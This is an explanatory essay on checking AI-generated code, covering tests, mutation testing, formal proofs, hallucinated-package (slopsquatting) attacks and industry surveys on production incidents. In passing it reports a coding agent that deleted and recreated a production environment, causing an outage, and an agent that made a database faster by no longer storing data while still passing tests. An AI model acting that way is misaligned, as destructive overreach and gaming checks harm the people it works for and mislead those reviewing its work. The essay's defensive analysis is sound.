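Suppose an agent writes a function to calculate the online shop's new 10% discount on large orders. The first check is compiling, which translates the code into a form that a computer can run. A compiler rejects a misspelled function name, or text where the code needs a number. Models now rarely make such mistakes. In Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), 99.9% of the models' code compiled.

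Unit tests come next. Each checks a single function, for example by confirming that a $200 order gets $20 off. They run quickly but don't show whether a function works with the rest of the shop.

Integration tests run several parts together. Suppose the discount function returns 20, meaning $20, but the checkout counts in cents. Both parts pass their unit tests, and the customer gets 20 cents off. A test that puts a whole order through the checkout would catch the bug. Integration tests are slower than unit tests, and they still miss problems that appear only in production.

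Static analysis also covers code that no test runs. The tool can trace data through the program and warn, for example, if text from the shop's search box ends up inside a database command. An attacker could use that flaw, known as SQL injection, to read other customers' orders. But a wrong discount would get past the tool, just as the faulty delivery rule did.

Finally, the team checks its outside packages, code that other people publish for anyone to use. A scanner looks up each package in lists of known vulnerabilities, so it can't find flaws that nobody has reported. *AI-driven Software Development* also lists scans for passwords left in the code, unsuitable licenses and unsafe settings.

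Of these checks, only the tests include any statement of what the shop wanted, so only they could catch a wrong discount.

### Wrong at exactly $100

The shop's owner asks for 10% off orders of $100 or more. The agent writes a function that gives the discount on orders *over* $100, so a customer who spends exactly $100 pays $10 too much.

If the agent then reads its own code to decide what to test, it might check that a $50 order gets no discount and a $150 order gets $15 off. Both tests pass. It might also check that a $100 order gets no discount, because that is what the code does, and this test passes too. A tester who starts from the owner's request would check that a $100 order gets $10 off, and that test fails.

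Many teams judge their tests by coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. The tests at $50 and $150 run every line and both outcomes of the condition, so coverage is 100%, but the fault is still there. Even a test that ran the function and ignored the result would count toward coverage. In *Beyond Code*, the report of a researchers' workshop, Burns, Elbaum and colleagues (2026) argue that AI is making traditional coverage metrics obsolete. That goes a bit far, because although high coverage is poor evidence that code works, low coverage still shows a team which code no test has run.

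Mutation testing measures whether the tests would notice a fault. A tool makes a small change to the code, producing a "mutant", and runs the tests again. If a test fails, it has killed the mutant. If they all pass, the mutant survives. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill. (Some mutants behave exactly like the original, and testers try to leave those out.)

Here are four mutants of the discount function. The last column adds two tests that the agent might write from its code, one expecting no discount at $100 and the other expecting $10.10 off at $101.

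| Change to the code | Tests at $50 and $150 | Tests at $50, $100, $101 and $150 |
|---|---|---|
| "Over 100" becomes "100 or more" | Survives | Killed |
| "Over 100" becomes "under 100" | Killed | Killed |
| "Over 100" becomes "over 101" | Survives | Killed |
| 10% becomes 11% | Killed | Killed |
| Mutation score | 50% | 100% |

The first two tests have full coverage but a mutation score of only 50%, so mutation testing has revealed a weakness that the coverage figure didn't show. But the first mutant is the correct program. The agent's extra tests kill it, which gives them a perfect score but locks in the fault, because they will now fail if anybody corrects the rule. Writing whatever test kills a surviving mutant can therefore make things worse. The mutant is most useful as a reason to ask the shop's owner what should happen at exactly $100.

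Property-based testing covers many more inputs. A developer states a rule that should always hold, and a tool tries to break it with generated examples. The choice of rule matters a great deal. "A larger order never gets a smaller discount" is true of the faulty function as well. "Every order of $100 or more gets 10% off" is false, but only at one amount. If the tool picks 1,000 amounts at random between $0 and $1,000, to the nearest cent, the probability that it tries $100.00 is

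1 − (1 − 1/100,001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%.

So the developer still has to direct the tool toward the amounts where the rule changes.

Agents can propose these rules too. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent infer rules from the code and documentation of 100 popular Python packages and then try to break them. On manual review, 56% of its bug reports were valid, as were 86% of the 21 highest-ranked reports. Documentation helps because it gives the agent a source of rules other than the code itself.

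### Tests that protect a fault

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often AI-written tests treat faulty behavior as correct. They planted faults in 145 past pull requests from three open-source projects, using only faults that the project's own tests missed. They then gave a model the code from before the change and the faulty code from after it, and had it write a test.

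Depending on the project, 8–17% of the tests were like the agent's test at $100, passing on the faulty code and failing on the correct code. Only 2.4–4.8% revealed the fault. Most of the others gave the same result on both versions.

Most test-generation tools make this worse because they keep a test only if it passes on the current code, so they would have thrown away the few tests that revealed the fault. After several later changes to the project, 83–91% of the harmful tests still enforced the faulty behavior. A developer who corrects the code then sees a test fail and may conclude that the correction is wrong.

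These figures come from artificial faults and a simulated developer who accepts every test without reading it. A person who checked the expected answers would catch some of the wrong ones. Checking them takes much less work than reviewing the code, because the shop's owner could read "a $100 order gets no discount" and see that it is wrong.

Another remedy is to hide the code from whoever writes a test's expected results. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Eistv, 2026) gave five models only a written requirement for each of 10 real bugs. The expected results they wrote matched the requirement more closely than they matched the program's behavior. The pilot was small, and the method won't help when the requirement is vague.

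### Are agents' tests worse than people's?

Recent agents seem to write tests at least as good as most human-written tests. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), Claude's tests killed 75% of mutants, Cursor's 65% and Codex's 55%, compared with 57% for human-written tests. The agents' tests also covered more of the unusual cases.

Leith (2026), in *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests*, studied tests that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote during ordinary work rather than in an exercise. Claude had built a software tool over several weeks and mostly decided for itself when to write tests. Leith undid the change that each test accompanied and found that 96.6% of Claude's tests then failed, compared with 97.7% in Django and 95.4% in Pandas, two well-known projects whose tests are mainly written by people.

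Both studies use the finished code as the standard. If somebody removed the shop's faulty discount function, the tests at $150 would fail, so Leith's method would count them as effective. The results are good evidence that agents' tests will catch later damage to working code, but not that the code was right to begin with.

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) had agents write tests for 165 programs from a detailed description, without seeing any code. It then ran the tests on versions of each program that broke one requirement. Claude Opus 5 caught 55.5% of these faults and GPT-6 Astra 50.1%, while the other four models caught less than 40%. Nearly all of the two leaders' tests were valid, meaning they passed on the correct program. When the same agents wrote the programs, the two leaders' programs passed about 92% of the reference tests. Egashira and colleagues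 conclude that agents can build software they cannot verify.

The faults were deliberately narrow. For example, one program was supposed to accept several files, but the faulty version ignored the second, so a test with a single file couldn't detect the fault. The 55.5% doesn't show that agents do worse than people, because no human testers attempted the task and the reference tests catch every fault by design. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol's effort setting from low to its highest increased its score from 31% to 47%, but also raised the cost per program from $0.45 to $2.40. A team could mistake a long list of passing tests for thorough testing, even though those tests would miss close to half of such faults.

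### Passing the tests and deserving to be merged

In an experiment published in March 2026, four maintainers of three open-source Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the tests of the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The maintainers weren't told who had written each change. They would not have merged about half of the AI-written changes that passed, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their reviews.

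That adjustment is large because the maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human-written changes they reviewed, all of which their projects had accepted years before. An adjusted rate of 50% therefore corresponds to a raw rate of about 34%. The maintainers rejected some changes over style, but others because they broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

The agents had one attempt each and couldn't respond to comments, which is harsher than normal work. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so today's agents would probably do better. OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on this benchmark because the scores increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw in training. The experiment is still good evidence that the tests left out a lot of what maintainers care about, since that gap depends more on the tests than on the models.

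Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI found that some tests in open-source projects accept only the solution their author had in mind. A team that treats every failed test as a fault in the code would reject correct code.

Some tests attached to a change add no evidence that it works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to make programs faster. In 17 of 28 merged changes, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slow code. The researchers measured 30 merged changes, and 9 brought no significant speedup or made the program slower. A team can catch empty tests with little effort by running each new test on the old code, where a test for a fix should fail.

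In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers were less willing to accept AI-generated changes than human-written ones without further explanation, although both had passed the automated checks. The difference was largest for changes meant to reorganize code without altering what it does, where 146 respondents rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. The reviewers' caution makes sense because existing tests rarely cover every behavior such a change must preserve.

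### What testers and developers report

DeviQA (2026), a company that sells testing services, published a survey of what it describes as 300 professional testers. Of these, 52% had seen more bugs since developers began using AI, and 58% had more testing work. None of them gave AI-generated code the top score for trust. Among those who described its faults, 58% named logical errors and 52% named unhandled edge cases (unusual inputs, such as an order of exactly $100). Only 10% named security flaws, but most testers don't look for those.

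The sample may be far smaller than 300. The trust scores are 3.2%, 6.5%, 61.3% and 29.0%, but 3.2% of 300 is 9.6 people, which isn't a whole number. All four scores match 1, 2, 19 and 9 people out of 31. The breakdown by experience fits groups of 5, 10, 8 and 8, also totalling 31. DeviQA mentions "the single SDET" (a tester who also programs), although SDETs supposedly make up a fifth of the sample. With 31 respondents, the margin of error on the 52% would be about 18 points either way, even for a random sample. The survey is therefore weak evidence that bugs have increased, although the kinds of fault it lists are plausible.

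LocalStack, which sells isolated cloud environments for testing, released its own report in October. *AI coding boom exposes cracks in cloud development* (Pogorelec, 2026) says that 65% of respondents' teams were producing at least twice as much code as before AI, and that 54% of respondents encountered more bugs in AI-generated code. The article gives no sample size.

LocalStack also found that 97% had seen production failures that staging environments can't reliably catch. Staging is a copy of the live system used for final tests. Its network, access rights and limits on computing power often differ from the real ones, so a change can work in staging and fail for customers. But a single failure is enough to count, as with "nearly all teams", and the figure doesn't separate AI-generated code from human-written code. The results on delay are more specific. For example, 42% wait more than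 10 minutes for staging to take in each update, and a team with twice as many updates has that wait twice as often.

### Proving that code is correct

A test checks one input, but a proof can cover all of them. A developer first writes a specification, an exact statement of what the code must do. A person or an AI model then writes a chain of logical steps showing that the code meets it, and a program called a proof checker verifies each step. For the discount, the specification might be:

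for every order total t, discount(t) = 0.1 × t if t ≥ 100, and 0 otherwise.

Nobody can prove this for the agent's function, because it is false at t = 100. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) explains that a checked proof rules out each kind of bug the specification describes, for every input.

If the specification also has "t > 100", the proof succeeds and the checker approves the wrong discount. A specification can also be correct but too weak. For example, a function that always returns zero satisfies "The discount is never negative".

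Proofs used to take experts years, so few projects attempted them, but that changed quickly in 2026. In a March talk titled *Lean*, de Moura (2026) reported that a general-purpose AI had converted the compression program zlib to Lean, the programming language and proof checker he created, and proved the converted program correct. By August, the best agent that Ye and colleagues tested could write both the code and the proofs for 27 of 43 small software projects, though no agent could do so for 10 of the 43.

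In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described proofs of security properties for 123 widely used open-source libraries. Claude started from each library's existing fuzz tests, which run a program on random inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash, and found hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed.

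The proofs total about 180 million lines, or roughly 33 for each instruction in the compiled code. The checker verifies them, so people need to read only the specification, which helps when reviewers are short of time.

*Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, November 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's agents had verified the core encryption of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions. The proof is more than three million lines long.

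In each of these successes, a short specification, such as "no input causes a crash", constrains a very large amount of code. The shop's discount rule, however, is about as long as its specification, so a proof would mostly mean writing the rule twice. Proving that a library never crashes also doesn't prove that it returns the right answers.

*Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) says the main property proved for the Lean version of the compression program is that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that leaves the data unchanged also satisfies this, so someone has to check separately that the files get smaller. Lorica also recalls an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The database passed every test, presumably because nobody had specified that it must keep the data.

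In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the hard part of verification is now writing specifications rather than proofs. Their company sells verification, but Ye and colleagues' experience with their own benchmark supports the claim. Some of the benchmark's specifications and reference programs still contained errors after manual review. The team found these errors only once agents could submit proofs that a specification was impossible to meet or a program was wrong.

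A proof's reliability also depends on the software that runs the program and the software that checks the proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing a verified version of zlib exposed a memory fault in Lean's runtime, the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof did not cover. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that Lean itself had a soundness bug, the kind that can let a checker accept a false proof, and advises some extra tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code. These faults are much rarer than ordinary programming errors, so a proof is still far stronger evidence than a set of tests.

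### Has AI-generated code stopped getting safer?

Veracode, which sells tools for finding security flaws, has tested more than 100 AI models. In its 28 July press release, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), Veracode announced that security had "stalled" at a pass rate of 56%, the average for the 11 models in its summer 2026 test. The pass rate in its first report was 55%.

Each model received 80 functions with part of the code missing and a comment describing what the missing part should do. The instructions didn't mention security, and every gap had both a safe and an unsafe solution. Veracode's static analysis tool then decided whether the model's solution was safe. The tasks covered four programming languages and four kinds of flaw:

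| Flaw | What can go wrong | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak encryption | Attackers can break an outdated method | 87% |
| SQL injection | A user's text becomes part of a database command | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | A user's text runs as code in somebody else's browser | 15% |
| Log injection | A user's text creates false entries in the system's records | 12% |

The overall result depends heavily on this mix of flaws. The pass rate would be about 85% with only the first two flaws and about 14% with only the last two. A model that solved every task of the first two kinds and did no better than average on the others would score just 57%. Models can therefore avoid some kinds of flaw far more often than others while the average stays flat near 56%.

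Cross-site scripting and log injection are harder because the right answer depends on where the text comes from. The code has to make text safe before using it if a customer typed it, but may not need to if the shop's own program produced it. Veracode acknowledges that a model working on a single function can't tell where the text came from. The failures still matter, because a cautious programmer might clean the text anyway, but a coding agent in a real repository can open the other files and check.

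The test also differed from real work in that Veracode didn't give the models the tools that let an agent run tests or a scanner and correct its code. Nobody checked whether the code did its job, although Veracode looked at a small sample and found almost no code that was safe only because it did nothing. No human programmers took the test, so it can't show whether AI-generated code is less secure than theirs.

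Newer models don't clearly do better on this test. *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026) lists GPT-5.5 first at 68%, followed by GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 at 62%. The previous year's leader, GPT-5 Mini, had scored 72%. That four-point difference is only about three of the 80 tasks, so it isn't good evidence of a decline either. The test predates the autumn 2026 models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

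Veracode's strongest argument is that when the share of unsafe code stays constant, teams add more flaws as they produce more code. Veracode's scanner detected every flaw in these results, so a team that runs a similar scanner before each merge should catch many of them. The 44% failure rate is therefore more useful as a reason to scan than as an estimate of how many flaws reach users.

### Packages that don't exist

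AI models sometimes suggest installing a package that doesn't exist. Usually the installation fails, and the developer or agent tries something else. But anyone can publish a package, so an attacker can prompt the same models for code, note the nonexistent packages they suggest, and publish malicious code under one of those names. The next developer who follows that suggestion can install the package without an error, and the attacker's code runs on their computer. This attack is called slopsquatting.

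In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) collected nearly 200,000 answers from five models and checked every package they mentioned against the public registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages did not exist when the model named them, and 2.2–3.4% of answers included at least one invented name. These rates are similar to those of the best commercial models of 2024. All five models invented the same 104 names, so a single fake package using one of these names could affect users of several companies' models.

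Attackers don't seem to be exploiting this widely yet. Only about 1% of the invented names were registered within six months, and not every registration is malicious. However, at least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously hosted malicious code that the registries removed, and somebody registered another with malicious code after Churilov's test. The models date from March 2026 or earlier and had no way to look up a package. An agent that checks the registry first will avoid names that don't exist, but a name an attacker has already registered passes that check.

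Confusing names add to the risk. Programmers refer to the image-processing package scikit-image as "skimage" in their code, so an agent might try to install "skimage" instead. *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a study of small models that run on a developer's own computer, found "skimage" among the suspicious names that do exist in Python's public registry. The study's classifier raised 179 flags, often several for the same name. Half were for names that didn't exist, and half were for real packages with suspicious details. Some of those packages are probably harmless, since one is by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox.

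The usual scan for known vulnerabilities offers little protection against a package that an attacker has just published. A scan at the pull request may also come too late, because the agent has probably already installed the package to run its tests. It is safer to let agents install only packages from an approved list and have a person approve each addition. An online shop that adds a few packages a year could do this in minutes.

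## Releasing code in stages and watching for failures

The online shop's delivery rule passed review, three tests and a scan but still undercharged customers. Some faults will reach production however carefully a team checks its code, so teams also try to limit how many people a fault affects and how long it lasts.

### From a few customers to all of them

In a staged release, the shop runs the old and new versions side by side and sends only some customers, say 5%, to the new one. If nothing goes wrong for a day or two, it raises the share to 25% and later to 100%. The faulty rule undercharges 200 orders a day once every customer has it, which costs the shop $1,200 a day, compared with about $60 a day during the first stage.

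Releasing code in stages limits how many customers use faulty code, but not always how many it harms. If the old and new versions write to the same database, the new one can damage the records of customers who never used it.

A feature switch is a setting that turns one part of a program on or off without installing a new version. If the delivery rule has one, the shop can turn the rule off within seconds and keep the rest of that week's changes. But the developer has to build the switch in beforehand, and the program has to work with the feature off. Each independent switch also doubles the number of combinations that need testing, so ten switches produce 1,024.

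Monitoring limits how long a fault lasts. The team tracks measures such as error rates, response times and sales, and the system alerts an engineer when one leaves its normal range. Monitoring catches only problems that somebody thought to measure. An alert for free delivery on orders where the customer paid less than $50 for the goods would catch the shop's fault on the first affected order, but anyone who thought of that alert would probably have spotted the fault during review.

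Rollback restores the previous version of the program, which stops further damage but doesn't reverse what the new version has already done. The shop won't get its $6 back unless it bills those customers again, and wrong entries stay in the database until somebody corrects them. The old version may also be unable to read records that the new one saved in a different format. Backups help with corrupted data, but restoring last night's copy can lose today's genuine orders. If an attacker has copied customers' addresses, the shop can't undo the leak.

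Rollback also removes every change in a release, including the good ones. If each change independently has a 4% chance of failing, a release with 10 changes has a 1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 34% chance of containing at least one failure. With 20 changes, the chance is 56%. A team that doubles its output with AI but still releases once a week could therefore roll back much more often, even if its code is no worse.

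### How much a clean trial proves

Suppose 3,000 independent requests to the new version all succeed. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that brings this probability down to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For any large number of successes, n, the same shortcut gives a limit of about 3/n.

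At a million requests a day, an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate allows up to 1,000 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the team can't tell from the trial. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the team would need three million successful requests. That would take three days with all of the traffic, or about ten months with 1% of it.

Some bugs are so rare that almost any trial would miss them. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) describes how Amazon's cloud business, AWS, combines AI with mathematical reasoning to find "one-in-a-million bugs" in open-source software. If a bug affects one request in a million, a trial with 3,000 requests has a 0.3% chance of triggering it.

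The calculation also assumes that the requests in the trial are a fair sample of later ones. If the shop issues coupons only in December, a trial in November provides no evidence about coupons, even with a million orders. "Success" usually just means that the program returned an answer without an error, so every undercharged order would count as a success.

A small trial also takes longer to reveal a fault. Suppose a fault affects 1% of requests, the site gets a million requests a day, and an alert goes off after 10 failures. The alert goes off after about a minute and a half with a full release, and after almost two and a half hours with 1% of the traffic. Ten requests have failed by then in both cases, so the advantage of the small trial comes after the alert. If an engineer takes 30 minutes to respond, about 200 more requests fail in the full release, compared with two in the trial.

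### What four surveys asked about production

In 2026, four companies asked engineers and managers how AI-generated code behaves once it is live. All four sell products for finding or preventing problems in live code.

Hanover Research surveyed 200 technology managers and executives in the United States for New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding report* (2026). All of them had a say in buying software, and New Relic sells monitoring software. In the survey, 62% said their engineers often trust AI-generated code enough to release it "without line-by-line manual verification". Those teams may still test the code, scan it, or have somebody read the risky parts. On its web page for the report, New Relic shortens this to "62% ship without verifying", which is a much stronger claim.

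On the same page, 78% of the leaders said that their organization's number of production incidents had increased over the past 12 months. The page shortens this to "78% more incidents", which sounds like a 78% rise in the number of incidents, but the figure doesn't measure the size of the increase. Of the same leaders, 94% rate AI-generated code as higher in quality than human-written code. New Relic's explanation is that the code looks good in review and then fails under real conditions. That may be right, but New Relic also reports that deployments became more frequent over the period, which would also produce more incidents.

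Lightrun's *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026* (2026) reports that 43% of AI-generated code needs manual debugging in production even after passing earlier tests. Lightrun, which sells tools for diagnosing problems in live software, surveyed 200 leaders responsible for releasing software and keeping it running. They work at large companies in the United States, the UK and the EU, according to IT Brief UK's *AI code needs production debugging, Lightrun report finds* (2026). The 43% is their estimate and does not come from company records. Debugging can mean anything from a ten-minute look at an odd log entry to a night spent restoring a broken checkout.

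Lightrun adds that 88% of organizations need two or three redeployments to publish a single AI-generated change. Some of these redeployments may fix problems with the change. But a careful team might also deploy a change several times as it moves through the stages of a release, so the figure doesn't necessarily mean the first attempt failed.

Qodo, which sells AI code review, had Censuswide survey 500 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States in March for *The AI Coding Paradox* (2026). The report's headline finding is that 89% of organizations have had at least one AI-related production incident. But "incident" includes bugs (44%), which almost any team that has used AI for a year could report, as well as broken code (44%) and security vulnerabilities (53%). Only 25% had an outage.

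The outage rate rose from 7% at companies with up to 50 employees to 40% at those with more than 10,000. Qodo links the high rate at the largest companies to a lack of automated gates, which block a merge if the code breaks certain rules. Only 68% of these companies had them. However, the smallest companies had the fewest gates of all (56%) and also the fewest outages. The volume of changes is a simpler explanation. If a small company has a 7% chance of at least one outage, a company that ships k times as many equally risky changes has a chance of

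1 − 0.93ᵏ.

This reaches 40% when k is about 7. A company with 200 times as many employees could easily ship seven times as many changes.

In the fourth survey, which Sauce Labs carried out with Wakefield Research, 80% of organizations had traced a production incident to AI-generated code. Sauce Labs also reports that 92% "aren't confident" their safeguards would catch an AI-driven failure before it reaches users. That result is much less striking if it includes everybody who chose "somewhat confident", just as Sonar's 96% included people with partial trust. In addition, 66% admitted compromising on quality or testing standards to meet a release deadline, a finding that is harder to explain away because it concerns what organizations did.

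### Why more incidents don't mean worse code

None of these surveys can show that AI-generated code fails more often than human-written code. For that, they would need the number of failures and the number of changes, separately for each kind of code. The following example shows why the number of incidents isn't enough:

| Situation | Changes a month | Share that fail | Incidents a month |
|---|---|---|---|
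| Before AI | 100 | 4% | 4 |
| Twice as many changes, equally risky | 200 | 4% | 8 |
| Twice as many changes, less risky | 200 | 3% | 6 |
| Same number of changes, riskier | 100 | 6% | 6 |

A manager in any of the last three situations would be among New Relic's 78%. The last two situations have the same number of incidents, although the code became safer in one and riskier in the other.

Tracing an incident to AI-generated code doesn't solve this problem. If AI writes half of a company's changes and those changes fail as often as the rest, each incident has a 50% chance of tracing back to AI. After three incidents, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. That is close to the figures from Qodo and Sauce Labs, even though the AI-written changes in this example fail no more often than the others.

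A better measure is the change failure rate, the share of changes that make the live service worse and need immediate repair. Reock uses an industry benchmark of 4%, compared with Lightrun's 43% and the 45% in a Harness survey. TechTarget describes Harness's figure as the share of deployments with AI-generated code that "lead to problems". The tenfold difference probably has more to do with the definitions of "failure", "problem" and "debugging" than with the code.

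Reock's data from more than 500 organizations, for April to June 2026, don't show a general rise in the change failure rate. Some organizations' rates rose by up to 3 percentage points, and others fell by as much. A rise from 4% to 7% would be serious, since it means 75% more failures for the same number of changes. But chance produces large swings at organizations with few deployments. With 100 deployments a quarter and a constant 4% risk, the difference between two quarters has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. With 1,000 deployments, the standard deviation is 0.9 points, and chance would rarely produce a 3-point swing. Reock says these swings existed before AI but that AI has made them larger.

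DORA's evidence for a decline is more consistent, but it comes from a survey with about 5,000 responses. Harvey (2025) says in *DORA 2025* that AI increases the amount of software teams deliver, "but often at the cost of stability". TechTarget reports that DORA expressed the effects in standard deviations, which don't translate directly into failures per 100 changes. TechTarget also explains that DORA's measure of instability combines the change failure rate with the amount of rework. A team that often releases small corrections would therefore look less stable even if its customers never noticed a failure.

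In *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game*, the blogger 7ynk3r (2026) writes that a 2026 DORA report on returns from AI gives a change failure rate that rises from 5% to 6% after adoption. The figures come from a financial model, so they may be assumptions rather than measurements. Even if they are accurate, the number of changes matters more than the higher rate. A team that went from 100 changes to 200 would go from 5 failures to 12. At the old rate it would have had 10, so the higher rate accounts for only two of the seven extra failures.

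Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) is the source of the claim that incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%. Faros compared records from the two quarters when each team used AI least with the two when it used AI most. The data cover 22,000 developers, but the results don't fit together well. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9%, and merged pull requests per developer rose by 16.2%. If the number of developers stayed the same, incidents per pull request should have risen by

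1.579/1.162 − 1 ≈ 36%.

The ratio could have more than tripled only if the number of pull requests fell by over half. The way Faros averages its results may explain the discrepancy. A team that goes from 1 incident per 100 pull requests to 10 has a 900% increase, and a few such teams can raise the average even if most teams hardly changed. The 36% is rough for the same reason, but it is closer to another of Faros's figures, a 28.7% rise in bugs per pull request.

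Pull requests also grew in size by 51.3%, so on these averages, bugs per line would have fallen by about 15%. Faros says it hasn't yet examined whether the increase in bugs and incidents remains after adjusting for size. AI may therefore have made each change riskier mainly by making it bigger, in which case smaller pull requests would help more than using less AI.

These results make it plausible that failures per change rose modestly at some organizations, but they don't establish a general rise. The slight fall in reverts at He and colleagues' company is evidence against a large rise.

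### Amazon's outages

Four severe incidents hit Amazon's shopping site within a week in early March 2026. During the worst, shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). Tom's Hardware reported that Amazon attributed this outage to a faulty code deployment.

The dispute is about AI's role in the incidents. The Financial Times saw a briefing note for an internal meeting about the outages. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes the note as describing a "trend of incidents" in recent months, with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The note also listed new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". Roytburg adds that somebody deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting,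 and that the Financial Times saw both versions.

Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. But Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and blames an engineer's mistake and systems that let it spread too widely.

Amazon's denial doesn't rule out what the briefing note described, at least for that incident, because an engineer who types a command on an AI tool's advice has made an AI-assisted change without using any AI-written code. But the note covered several months and Amazon's statement covers one week, so neither shows how many of the earlier incidents involved AI. It is also unclear whether the deletion removed an error or an accurate but embarrassing statement.

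Amazon and the press also disagree about the response. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) covered reports that the meeting was mandatory, while Amazon called it a routine weekly review. Amazon also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. Yet Roytburg cites an internal note, obtained by CNBC, in which senior vice president Dave Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store. The denial and the note can both be true if the extra checks apply to every change in those areas, whether or not AI wrote it.

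An earlier outage at AWS is a clearer example of an agent acting in production. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, which cited four unnamed people, a 13-hour interruption occurred in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon doesn't dispute the outage, but says that a misconfigured access role caused it and that this could have happened with any tool. It also says the outage affected one cost-tracking service in one region and that no customers contacted it about the problem.

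That outage may have required both wrongly set permissions and a bad decision by the agent. The agent couldn't have deleted the environment without permission to do so, and an engineer with the same permission might have chosen a less destructive repair. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for access to production. If the newspaper's account is right, rolling back the code wouldn't have helped much, because the system that ran the code was gone.

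Both cases suggest that agents' advice and actions need controls, as well as their code. Neither shows that AI-generated code fails more often, although Qodo presents the March outages as part of its "incident record". Amazon has continued to favor AI. In October, Terkowitz (2026) told Amazon's engineers in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* that AI would be "at the center of software engineering practice" and urged them to adopt it as soon as possible.

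### Can fast recovery replace earlier checks?

Reock argues that a team can tolerate a higher failure rate if recovery is fast and automated. The arithmetic supports this for many ordinary changes. Suppose 4% of changes fail, a failure costs $10,000 an hour when it affects every customer, and careful review would prevent half the failures.

If the team releases to everyone at once and takes four hours to recover, the expected loss is 0.04 × 4 × $10,000 = $1,600 per change. Review saves $800, which is clearly worth an engineer's hour. If the team releases to 5% of customers and recovers within half an hour, the expected loss drops to $10, and review saves $5.

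If one failure in 100 also exposes customer data, at a cost of $1 million, the expected loss per change rises by $400. A staged release doesn't reduce that amount if the flaw exposes the whole database, and rollback comes too late. Review is then worth about $200 again, nearly all of it because of these exposures, which happen once in 2,500 changes.

Such failures don't seem unusual. In the New Relic survey, 29% of leaders reported data-integrity problems from AI-generated code in the past six months, and 28% reported new security vulnerabilities. Vulnerabilities are especially hard to catch by monitoring, because the program works normally until somebody attacks it.

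There is also some doubt about how fast teams recover, since Reock found that recovery times after failed deployments were getting longer. Google Cloud, summarizing DORA's research, says that more changes lead to instability without strong automated testing, mature version control and fast feedback. Faros disputes that good engineering practices protect a team, because in its data quality fell just as much at organizations that had them before AI. Faros has an advantage over DORA's survey because it measures what happened in the teams' systems, but problems with its incident figures weaken its rebuttal. Even if good practices don't stop failures from becoming more common, they can still make each one shorter.

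Fast recovery works best for a service with plenty of traffic, where failures are obvious and do little lasting harm, such as the recommendations on the shop's home page. It works badly for software that controls a medical device or a car's brakes, where the first failure can injure someone. Bank transfers have a similar problem, since the money may be gone before anyone notices. Software on customers' own devices is also hard to roll back, because some devices are offline and some owners put off updates.

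Staged release also fails for code that runs too rarely to test on live traffic. A calculation for the annual tax return might run once a year, for every customer at once, so the first real use is also the full release. The shop's delivery rule runs all day, but its failures look like ordinary sales. In both cases, it takes much less effort to have somebody check a few expected results by hand before the release.
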